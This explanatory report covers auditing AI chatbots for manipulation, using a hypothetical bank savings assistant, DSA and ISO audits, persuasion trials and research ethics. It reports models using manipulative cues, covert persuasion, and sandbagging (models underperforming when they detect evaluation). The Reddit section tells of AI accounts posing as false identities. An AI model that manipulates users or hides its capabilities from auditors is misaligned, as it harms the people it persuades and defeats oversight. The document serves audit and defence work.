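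Other reviews support much of this criticism. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* finds that the first round largely neglected platform design and said too little about data and methods. In a separate commentary on recommender systems, the institute concludes that an audit's effectiveness depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines key terms. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the reports on nineteen services and found significant problems in verifying their transparency practices.

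In the auditors' partial defence, nobody had settled what a good assessment of systemic risk looks like. Their reports also revealed some of the platforms' internal standards, such as Facebook's interpretation of "timely" as 72 hours in one complaints rule. The 2026 reports are now out, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that should make it easier to check whether platforms acted on earlier comments.

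ChatGPT will soon be audited too, because the Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The auditor will have to examine how OpenAI assesses the service's systemic risks. Article 25 will probably fall outside the audit because it applies to online platforms, not search engines.

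### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

Bodies that certify AI management systems must meet ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), which adds requirements for AI to the general standard for certifiers. The British standards body BSI (2025) says in its edition of the standard that certifiers must now comply with it to offer accredited certification against ISO/IEC 42001.

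To prevent conflicts of interest, the final ISO/IEC draft, from January 2025, bars a certifier from advising a certification client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certifier also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". It may teach public courses if it sticks to generic, publicly available information. It must also have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

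The certifier must define the knowledge its auditors need, including AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business. A team examining the savings assistant would need to understand language models and retail banking.

The draft bases audit time partly on how many people in the organisation work on AI. That is reasonable for auditing a management system, but a team of six can run a chatbot for 400,000 customers, so the audit could be short even though the possible harm is large.

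### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander note that ISO/IEC 42006 covers the auditor's impartiality but not the AI tools the auditor uses or whether someone could have altered the evidence. They propose grading all three from 0 to 3 and using the lowest grade for the whole audit. If a regulator's auditor used a bank's own model to analyse the bank's unverified account of itself, the audit would get 0.

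The grade for tools reflects a problem with using AI to read transcripts. If the auditor's model belongs to the same family as the savings assistant, both may miss the same manipulative phrasing. Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because *n* reviewers whose mistakes have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine language models from seven families that was equivalent to only about two independent reviewers, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

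Suppose the bank hires a consultancy, which scores 2 for independence from the client. The consultancy scores another 2 for using another vendor's model and tools, but only 1 for relying on logs the bank could rewrite. The audit's grade is therefore 1. The bank could improve it by sending an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, so that any later change would be detectable.

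The proposal is more useful as a checklist than as a score. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team with different AI tools catches far more hidden faults than an outside firm using the client's own model. The figures depend on assumed values rather than measurements of real audits, but they are still a good reason for the bank to ask an outside firm which model it uses.

### Which questions need which access

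An auditor should start from the audit's question and request only the access needed to answer it, because extra access takes time and exposes customers' data.

| Question | Access needed | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant state the withdrawal terms before recommending the product? | Outputs only, through ordinary accounts | Whether customers with other histories get the same answers |
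| Did the bank want it to press hesitant customers? | System prompt, training rewards, ranking objectives and sales targets | Whether the assistant follows them |
| How often does it return to a fear that a customer disclosed? | User logs | What those customers would have done otherwise |
| Does it change what customers buy? | Internal experiments, or permission to run a new one, with purchase records | Whether any change came from manipulation or fair argument |
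| What could the model do without its safeguards? | The developer's least restricted version and its reasoning traces | How often customers would encounter this |

A recommender system's ranking objective plays a role similar to that of the system prompt. An auditor who knows that a video feed ranks clips by expected viewing time still needs logs or an experiment to learn whether people watch longer than they meant to.

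Internal experiments are often the most valuable evidence an auditor can request. A company that tested five sales messages on real customers may already know which one changed their decisions and by how much. It may also have stopped a test when complaints rose, so the auditor should ask for abandoned experiments as well as successful ones.

The bank can supply everything in the table except the last row, which it has to request from the model's developer. The developer may share an external evaluator's report if confidentiality allows.

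### Wrong versions and missing data

Even with generous access, an audit can be misleading if the system changes during the audit. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recall that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. Researchers in other projects repeatedly waited for data that companies had promised, or received data with errors that undermined their published work.

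The savings assistant could change if the developer updates the model, even if the bank does nothing, and a test account might not show the personalised offers that customers see. The auditor should therefore record the version at the start of each session and compare the test conversations with live ones from the same days.

Incomplete data can also look complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the company's tool had stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint would have confirmed that the files were unaltered, even though each might have contained only the beginning of a page. A log that kept only the first 20 messages of every conversation would have the same fault, and pressure on a hesitant customer may well begin later.

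### Audits that a provider cannot recognise

A company that knows which questions are part of an audit can give better answers to them. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made the platform look cleaner to the regulators without the expense of systematically checking advertisers.

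In a test with 400 queries divided equally between two groups, a company could hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing just two answers. If the auditor already knew the true answers to 20 of the queries, and the company couldn't tell which ones, the auditor would have about a 10% chance of catching at least one changed answer (1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰).

Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer a much larger set of queries and commit to its answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to collect only the answers it needs for the audit, without revealing which ones they are. To cheat, the company would have to change many more answers, which makes cheating easier to detect.

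They worked this out for yes-or-no decisions and fairness, not for manipulation. An audit conversation is harder to hide in this way because the auditor's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply, so the auditor can't write all the queries in advance. For the savings assistant, a practical substitute is to use test accounts that look like customers' accounts and spread the sessions over several weeks. One person outside the product team would keep the list of test accounts so that the bank could cancel any purchases afterwards.

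### The access request for the savings assistant

An outside auditor could send the bank this request before signing a contract:

1. Please list every version of the assistant that customers used between 1 January and 30 June, with its dates, underlying model and system prompt. Tell us at least five business days before any planned change during the audit, and immediately about any other change.
2. Send us the commission terms and sales targets for the product, along with any training rewards or ranking rules that affect what the assistant recommends.
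3. Set up 40 test accounts that the product team cannot distinguish from customers' accounts. The head of customer protection should hold the list.
4. Give us read access to the complete conversation logs, with names removed. We will draw our own sample of 3,000 conversations in which a customer mentions a personal fear from each age group, over 70 and under.
5. For the customers in those conversations, send us the purchases, withdrawals, penalties and complaints recorded so far, linked by a code instead of a name.
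6. Send us the results of every experiment on the assistant's wording or the order of its products, including any that you stopped early.
7. Provide a working copy of the assistant without its sales instructions, for use as a neutral version.
8. Ask the model's developer for its latest results on manipulation and any external evaluator's report it can share.
9. With each file, state the period and customers it covers, what is missing, and why.
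10. Allow us at least 20 business days after the last item arrives. If an item is late, our deadline moves by the same amount.
11. Our fee is fixed and does not depend on the findings. You may correct factual errors and ask us to remove personal data or trade secrets. We may publish our conclusions 30 business days after you receive them.

The auditor needs the separate samples in item 4 because 3,000 conversations drawn from all customers would include only about 360 with people over 70. Even if none of those 360 showed the problem, the auditor could rule out only rates above about 0.8%, which is eight times the bank's threshold of 1 in 1,000.

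The bank will probably resist item 6 most, since an old experiment could show that the bank knew which messages worked on frightened customers. If it refuses, the auditor can still do the rest of the work but should name the missing item next to the finding it affects. Refusing item 5 is more serious, because the auditor could not tell whether customers lost money.

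## Measuring whether the system changes people's decisions

Once the bank hands over its logs and a working copy of the savings assistant, the auditor can measure the assistant's propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics) and its efficacy (how much it changes what people believe or do).

An auditor can use five main methods, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest: reading transcripts, simulating users, running automated accounts on the live service, holding randomised trials with recruited people, and experimenting on the service's own users. Only the last two can measure whether the system changes people's decisions.

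### Reading transcripts

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check Gemini 3 Pro's replies in their public policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A bank's chatbot could therefore use some manipulative cues even if the bank only told it which product to sell.

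Automated counts like these need checking. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear, expert-labelled examples, but it matched human reviewers only 57% of the time on a harder set. Experts agreed with the model more than with lay reviewers, though that agreement was weak.

False alarms matter most when a tactic is rare. The bank's threshold is 1 revived fear per 1,000 relevant conversations, or 3 in a sample of 3,000. If the judging model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it would add about 30 false cases. People therefore have to read every flagged conversation, plus a sample of the unflagged ones to see what the model misses.

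Even an accurate count of tactics doesn't show which ones work. Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's goal when it appealed to fear or guilt. Their beliefs changed more when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear more often when participants were stubborn.

Comparing many outputs can also reveal a slant that no single reply would. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics without changing the posts' meaning. One model, Google's Gemma, shifted the opinions expressed in the posts on every topic, usually towards being in favour.

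The researchers also tested "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok, by running it from X's published instructions. Grok supplied supporting context more often for posts against abortion than for posts defending abortion rights, and the researchers traced this difference to one guideline in the instructions. The finding is useful because X could change the guideline, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

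### Simulating users

Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations in which a language model played the participant, with different levels of expertise and resistance. In these conversations, 64.5% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers told it to use such cues, and 22.3% did when they gave it only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than double those in conversations with real people. When the researchers told Gemini only to help the participant decide, the rate was 1.9%.

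The instructions ranked in the same order in the simulation as in the real conversations, but the simulated rates were badly wrong. An auditor can therefore use simulated customers to compare two versions of the savings assistant or to search for rare failures, but not to estimate the rates reported in findings about real customers.

Simulations can also explore how influence spreads between people. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model of a social network, an AI system edits each opinion before other people read it:

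*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion at time *t*, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). λᵢ is the weight they give their original opinion, *W*ᵢⱼ is how much person *j* influences person *i*, and *f* is the AI's edit.

Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5 and gives that starting opinion a weight of 0.2, and the AI moves every post 5% of the way towards 1. A single edit shifts a post from 0.5 to 0.525. People then write from their shifted opinions and the AI edits those posts too, so opinion settles at about 0.58, more than three times the shift from a single edit.

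The size of that effect depends on the assumed numbers. The model gives an auditor of a writing tool or a feed a reason to take small biases seriously, but it doesn't measure their effects. It wouldn't apply to the savings assistant, which doesn't carry messages between customers.

### Running automated accounts

Automated accounts, often called sock puppets, use the live service as a customer would, so they test the system that people get, including its personalisation.

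KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes how the Slovak research institute audited TikTok this way. A language model classified each recommended video from its description and a transcript of its audio. If the video matched the interest the researchers had given the account, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after a second or two. On a test set of 350 videos, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time.

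In one audit, KInIT gave adult and child accounts the same interests, such as beauty or gaming. TikTok appeared to respect the Digital Services Act's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but only for formal advertisements. An auditor who checked only those would have missed that influencers' promotions and unlabelled commercial videos followed the child accounts' interests even more closely than formal advertisements followed the adult accounts' interests.

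These accounts can't show whether a child bought anything. They also like and bookmark every gaming video they see, which few teenagers do, so a real teenager's feed may adapt less sharply.

The auditor of the savings assistant could pair the 40 test accounts so that the two in each pair follow the same script and differ only in the customer's age. If the older "customer" came under more pressure in 15 of the 20 pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 4% of the time.

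### Why a comparison group is needed

The ban on manipulation depends on whether people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Nobody can observe what the same customer would have done in a different conversation, so researchers randomly assign people to groups, which makes the groups alike on average before the test begins. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from what the groups experienced. Phishing experiments use the same method.

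Suppose 360 of 1,000 people choose the commission product after talking to the savings assistant, and 300 of 1,000 similar people choose it after receiving neutral information. The best estimate is that the assistant added a net 60 purchases, since it may have put some people off while persuading others. The auditor doesn't know which customers' decisions it changed.

Comparing the assistant's users with customers who never opened it would work less well, because people who open a savings chatbot are probably already thinking about savings.

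### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues studied public policy, finance and health separately in the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). They randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- **Baseline:** the participant read information cards that favoured one side.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the participant chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate.
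- **Explicit steering:** Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, read the cards or chatted with Gemini for at least five turns, and then rated their view again. A belief counted as flipped if someone who started on the opposing side crossed the midpoint. It counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the goal moved at least half of the remaining distance.

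Participants could then act on their view. In the US finance study, they divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could also ask to discuss the plan with an adviser and stake a $1 bonus on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate. In the health studies, they could consult an adviser or give up part of their bonus to try a dietary supplement.

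The table gives odds ratios for Gemini compared with the cards. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with Gemini. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes 1, so there may be no effect.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Strengthened belief | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
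| | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Action without money | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16* | 1.05* |
| Action with money | Explicit | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |

Odds ratios can make an effect seem larger than it is. With explicit steering in finance, 327 participants flipped and 175 didn't. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 didn't. The odds ratio is (327/175) / (153/282) = 3.44, but the percentage who flipped was 65% with steering and 35% with the cards.

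Gemini had its strongest effects in finance and its weakest in health, where non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Success in one domain did not predict success in another. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety rules on health may have made it less engaging, and participants in the health studies found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

The cards explain part of the difference too. In the health studies, the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, and 58% of the participants who could strengthen their belief did so after reading them. In finance, only 17% did. With explicit steering, Gemini strengthened beliefs for 59% of such participants in health and 49% in finance, so its absolute rate was higher in health even though its odds ratio was higher in finance. Similarly, the savings assistant would look more influential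 when compared with a dull leaflet than with a slick brochure. The auditor therefore has to justify the choice of comparison before seeing any results.

Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but the instruction usually made no significant difference to what participants believed or did. The exceptions were the measure of strengthened beliefs for finance and both belief measures for health. Giving a chatbot a one-sided goal may matter more than telling it to use manipulative tactics.

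Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the studies took place in the EU, so an auditor working under the AI Act can reuse the method but shouldn't assume the results apply there. The stakes were small and the funds fictional, and King cautions that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

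### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported four randomised experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change caused by just chatting or by answering twice.

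In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people's views by about 14 points more than the control chat did. The human persuaders all did worse:

- Random members of the public managed 4.7 points.
- Professional canvassers managed 6.9.
- The best performers from a persuasion tournament managed 7.2.
- Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7.

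The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it was only about as persuasive as the debaters. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with 12 for the restricted one. The number of checkable claims closely tracked how persuasive a conversation was, and predicted this better than the number of accurate claims alone.

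Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This makes it harder to separate persuasion from deception. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by supplying information, but people cannot properly weigh claims if they can't tell which ones are false. An auditor should therefore fact-check the savings assistant's messages as well as look for pressure, and test the assistant at the length and speed that customers experience.

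The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still detectable. The effect on a new donation had disappeared after about four and a half months. A temporary effect can still matter, because a bank customer who signs a five-year contract during the chat is bound by it even if her enthusiasm fades.

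### Influence in ordinary use

In studies with recruited participants, the researchers choose what people talk about. An experiment on a service's own users can show how the system affects people who came for their own reasons, and it can record real purchases. The auditor should randomly assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one version of the system. Otherwise, returning users could see both versions, making it harder to separate their effects.

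The closest public example is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it in daily life. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

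Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would equal a shift of 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 95% interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert persuasion may have had no effect.

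One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Although the researchers had added economic news and conversation prompts to encourage the topic, 40% of the participants in the chatbot's group never encountered it. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the arguments, the researchers divided the overall effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share who received them. The result, 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07, is still far below 0.36. Another probable reason is that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument.

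Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. They add that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time, because the arguments have to appear in what it writes.

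The study covered one issue and used deliberately restrained instructions. Participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, the study is good evidence that a general chatbot can't easily shift political views by slipping in an occasional argument.

It is much less reassuring about the savings assistant. Customers open the assistant to talk about savings, so it never has to wait for a chance to raise the subject, and it can ask for a decision right away. This is probably closer to the single open conversation, even if customers don't know about the commission.

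### The Code of Practice's tests of rigour

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed all three for EU evaluations when no standards for such tests existed. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for meeting these requirements, including in studies with people.

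*Internal validity* means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. The Code's examples include using large enough samples, controlling for other possible causes, and hiding the test condition from the people who label the data. Randomised trials have strong internal validity. DeepMind's correlations between individual cues and belief change are weaker in this respect, partly because the researchers tested many correlations without correcting for chance findings.

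*External validity* means that the result also holds outside the test. The Code suggests documenting how the test differs from the real world. In a savings trial, the main difference may be that participants are spending someone else's money.

*Reproducibility* means that other people can repeat the evaluation under the same conditions and get consistent results. DeepMind published the materials for its studies. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code but withheld most transcripts, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. That seems reasonable, although it means outsiders can't check what the AI wrote.

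The Code also requires adequate elicitation, which means trying hard enough to bring out what a model can do. Evaluators must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and must give it the tools it would have in actual use. They might also let it use more computation before it answers, or train it further. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers have reported flexible limits on text length in cyber tests.

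To elicit manipulation, an auditor could try twenty sales prompts instead of one. This would show how manipulative the savings assistant could become if a manager rewrote its instructions. To learn how the assistant affects customers now, the auditor has to use the bank's actual prompt.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may also hide what it can do by underperforming when it detects an evaluation. Researchers call this sandbagging, and the Code treats it as deception.

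As one check, the auditor can replay real conversations by feeding past customers' opening messages to the test copy and comparing its replies with those the customers received. Velez and colleagues used a similar method to predict how often their chatbot would raise basic income. Suppose the savings assistant revived a fear in 12 of 3,000 live conversations but in none of 3,000 replays. If the true rates were equal, all 12 cases would fall in the same group, live or replayed, only about once in 2,000 times.

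Such a gap would not prove that the model had recognised the test. The bank might have given the auditor a different version from the one its customers use, or the test customers might have reacted differently from real ones after the opening message. Gemini used manipulative cues about twice as often with simulated people as with real ones, and that difference can be explained without deception. The auditor should check the version first, then change one feature of the test at a time, such as the account names or the style of the messages. Any mention of being tested in the model's chain of thought would be a useful lead.

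Trials with people reduce this problem because the messages are genuine, but a participant who types "I'm doing this for a study" could reveal the test to the assistant. The auditor can look for such remarks and check whether the assistant became more careful after them.

### The savings assistant's trial

Suppose the auditor recruits 2,000 people, with the consent and debriefing that such a trial requires. Half talk to the version of the assistant that customers use. The other half get neutral information from the copy without sales instructions. Everyone then chooses from the same savings products. In the first group, 36% choose the commission product, compared with 30% in the second, a difference of 6 percentage points.

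The standard error of the difference measures how much it would vary by chance if the auditor repeated the trial:

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or about 1.9 to 10.1 points. It excludes zero, so the assistant probably changes some decisions. The best estimate is one extra purchase for every 17 people, but the data are compatible with anything from one in 10 to one in 53. The estimate is well above the 2 points at which the bank promised to investigate. Determining whether the extra purchases harm anyone requires a separate calculation.

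The trial does not show why people bought more. It could help to add a third group in which the assistant still promotes the product but may not return to a fear that someone has disclosed. If about 36% of this group also chose the product, returning to the fear probably didn't cause the extra sales. DeepMind's results make that quite possible. If the figure fell to 31%, the auditor would have much better evidence that returning to the fear distorted decisions.

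#### How many people the trial needs

The auditor should calculate the size of the trial before recruiting anyone. A common target is 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The auditor needs about 1,370 people per group to detect a rise of 5 points, from 30% to 35%. With 1,000 per group, the chance of detecting it is about two in three. Detecting a 2-point rise, the bank's own threshold, would take about 8,400 per group. A trial of 2,000 people that found no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant stays below that threshold.

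#### Older customers

Only 12% of the assistant's users are over 70, so a random sample of 1,000 users in each group would include about 120 of them. With samples that small, the 95% interval around a difference of 6 percentage points would run from about −6 to 18. The trial would reliably detect an effect on users over 70 only if it were about 17 points or more.

If the assistant raised purchases by 5 points among younger customers and 13 points among older ones, the overall increase would be only 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 13, or about 6 points.

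The auditor should therefore oversample people over 70, recruiting far more of them than their share of customers. With 1,370 older and 1,370 younger people in each group, or 5,480 participants in total, the trial could detect a 5-point effect at either age. Without oversampling, it would need more than 11,000 people per group to include enough older people. When combining the results, the auditor must weight each age by its real share of customers, because a simple average of 5 and 13 would give a misleading 9. Showing that the effect is 5 points larger among older people would take roughly twice as many participants.

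#### Customers who mention a fear

The same problem is worse for fears, because only 2% of users mention one. If reviving the fear increased purchases by 10 points among those users, the average across all users would rise by only 0.2 points. Detecting that in a general trial would take about 820,000 people per group, twice the assistant's monthly users.

Randomising customers when they mention a fear would be far more efficient, with half continuing with the usual assistant and half with the neutral version. About 8,000 customers mention a fear each month, so a live trial could recruit the 16,800 people needed to test the bank's 2-point threshold in a little over two months, if few of them were repeat visitors.

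## Treating the people in the tests ethically

In the savings trial, half the participants, many of them over 70, would talk to a chatbot that the auditor suspects of manipulating people. Telling participants exactly what to watch for would protect them, but it could spoil the result, because someone who expects appeals to fear may resist them better than an ordinary customer would.

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares these studies to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. It cites a 2023 experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which merely asking people whether they agreed with conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the question offered another explanation to choose from. An auditor's questionnaire can therefore influence people too. For example,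 asking "Do you agree that long-term products keep savings safe?" could make people more likely to believe it.

### The rules of research ethics

No single code covers every influence test. The Declaration of Helsinki covers medical research, the US Common Rule covers research that the federal government funds or conducts, and the American Psychological Association (APA) has a code for psychologists. A bank's audit could fall outside all three, but an auditor can still apply parts of them.

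Informed consent means that people agree freely after learning the purpose, procedure and risks, and can leave at any time without penalty. US rules let an ethics board waive consent under conditions listed by Sen and colleagues: the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research could not practicably happen without it, and participants learn more afterwards where appropriate. The word "practicably" is the most open to argument, because a trial with consent is nearly always possible but may be less realistic.

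The APA code permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. Under the Common Rule, adults in some low-risk studies can agree beforehand to let researchers mislead them about the study's purpose.

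An independent committee should review the plan before recruitment starts. Such committees are more common in North America than elsewhere. A consultancy is unlikely to have one, so the auditor may need to work with a university or pay for an outside review.

Children need extra protection, and US rules generally require a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement. Medical infection trials avoid vulnerable people almost entirely and favour healthy adults aged 18 to 30. The savings trial can't do the same, because it has to measure the effect on older customers. The auditor could include people over 70 but screen out anyone with dementia, a recent bereavement or serious money trouble. The trial would then probably understate the harm to the customers most at risk, and the auditor should say so in the report.

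### What the AI Act allows

Under Article 2(8), the EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. The European Commission says developers may experiment at that stage with techniques that the manipulation ban could cover in a consumer product. A separate exclusion covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli. The Commission still expects researchers to follow recognised ethical standards, and data protection law continues to apply.

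The pre-release exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to check that it conforms to the Act. A pilot with a bank's customers may meet that definition, but a trial with recruited people and pretend money probably does not.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act provides a route for real-world tests before release, but only for high-risk systems. It covers those listed in Annex III and, since the 2026 amendments, those in certain regulated products such as toys. Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, which includes cars. The main conditions in Article 60 are:

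- The market surveillance authority must approve a testing plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law says otherwise.
- The test may last six months, with one possible extension of another six.
- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.
- Participants may withdraw without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data.

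Article 61 requires participants to consent in advance, after learning the nature and objectives of the test, any likely inconvenience, how long it will last, their rights, and how to ask for a reversal of the system's output. Article 60 makes an exception only for some law enforcement tests. The provider of a campaign chatbot would struggle to test covert persuasion under these rules, because it would have to tell voters what the test was for.

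Neither article applies to the savings assistant, which is not high-risk, so the Act has no detailed consent rules for testing it, as it does for software that sorts job applications. Since the assistant is already in use, the pre-release exclusion no longer covers the live version, and the ban on manipulation applies to it. A bank that gave some customers a more frightening script as an experiment could breach the ban. An auditor can avoid most arguments about the exclusions by designing the trial so that nobody could suffer significant harm.

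### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView. In this Reddit forum of almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions: the AI saw only the post, the AI also received a profile of the post's author, or the AI was a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Another model inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics for the profile from their last 100 posts and comments. The instruction to this profiling model, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers*, falsely stated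 that the users had given informed consent.

Some accounts in the experiment posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or social identity.

The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers informed nobody beforehand and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The committee's advice was not binding, and the researchers say in their summary that the committee approved the study. The forum's moderators add that the committee had authorised values-based arguments, and that the researchers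 switched to personalised ones without consulting it again (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*).

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The moderators objected that the researchers had profiled and manipulated people who had not consented. Individual consent would not have solved a wider problem that Sara Gilbert of Cornell University raised. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she said users might stop trusting that they were debating with people, which the forum depends on.

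In their defence, the researchers pointed out that the forum's users ask for opposing arguments, and said a team member had checked every comment for harm. They also argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. In a Reddit comment quoted in The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), they wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" for a realistic test. In its response to the moderators, the university called the risks minimal.

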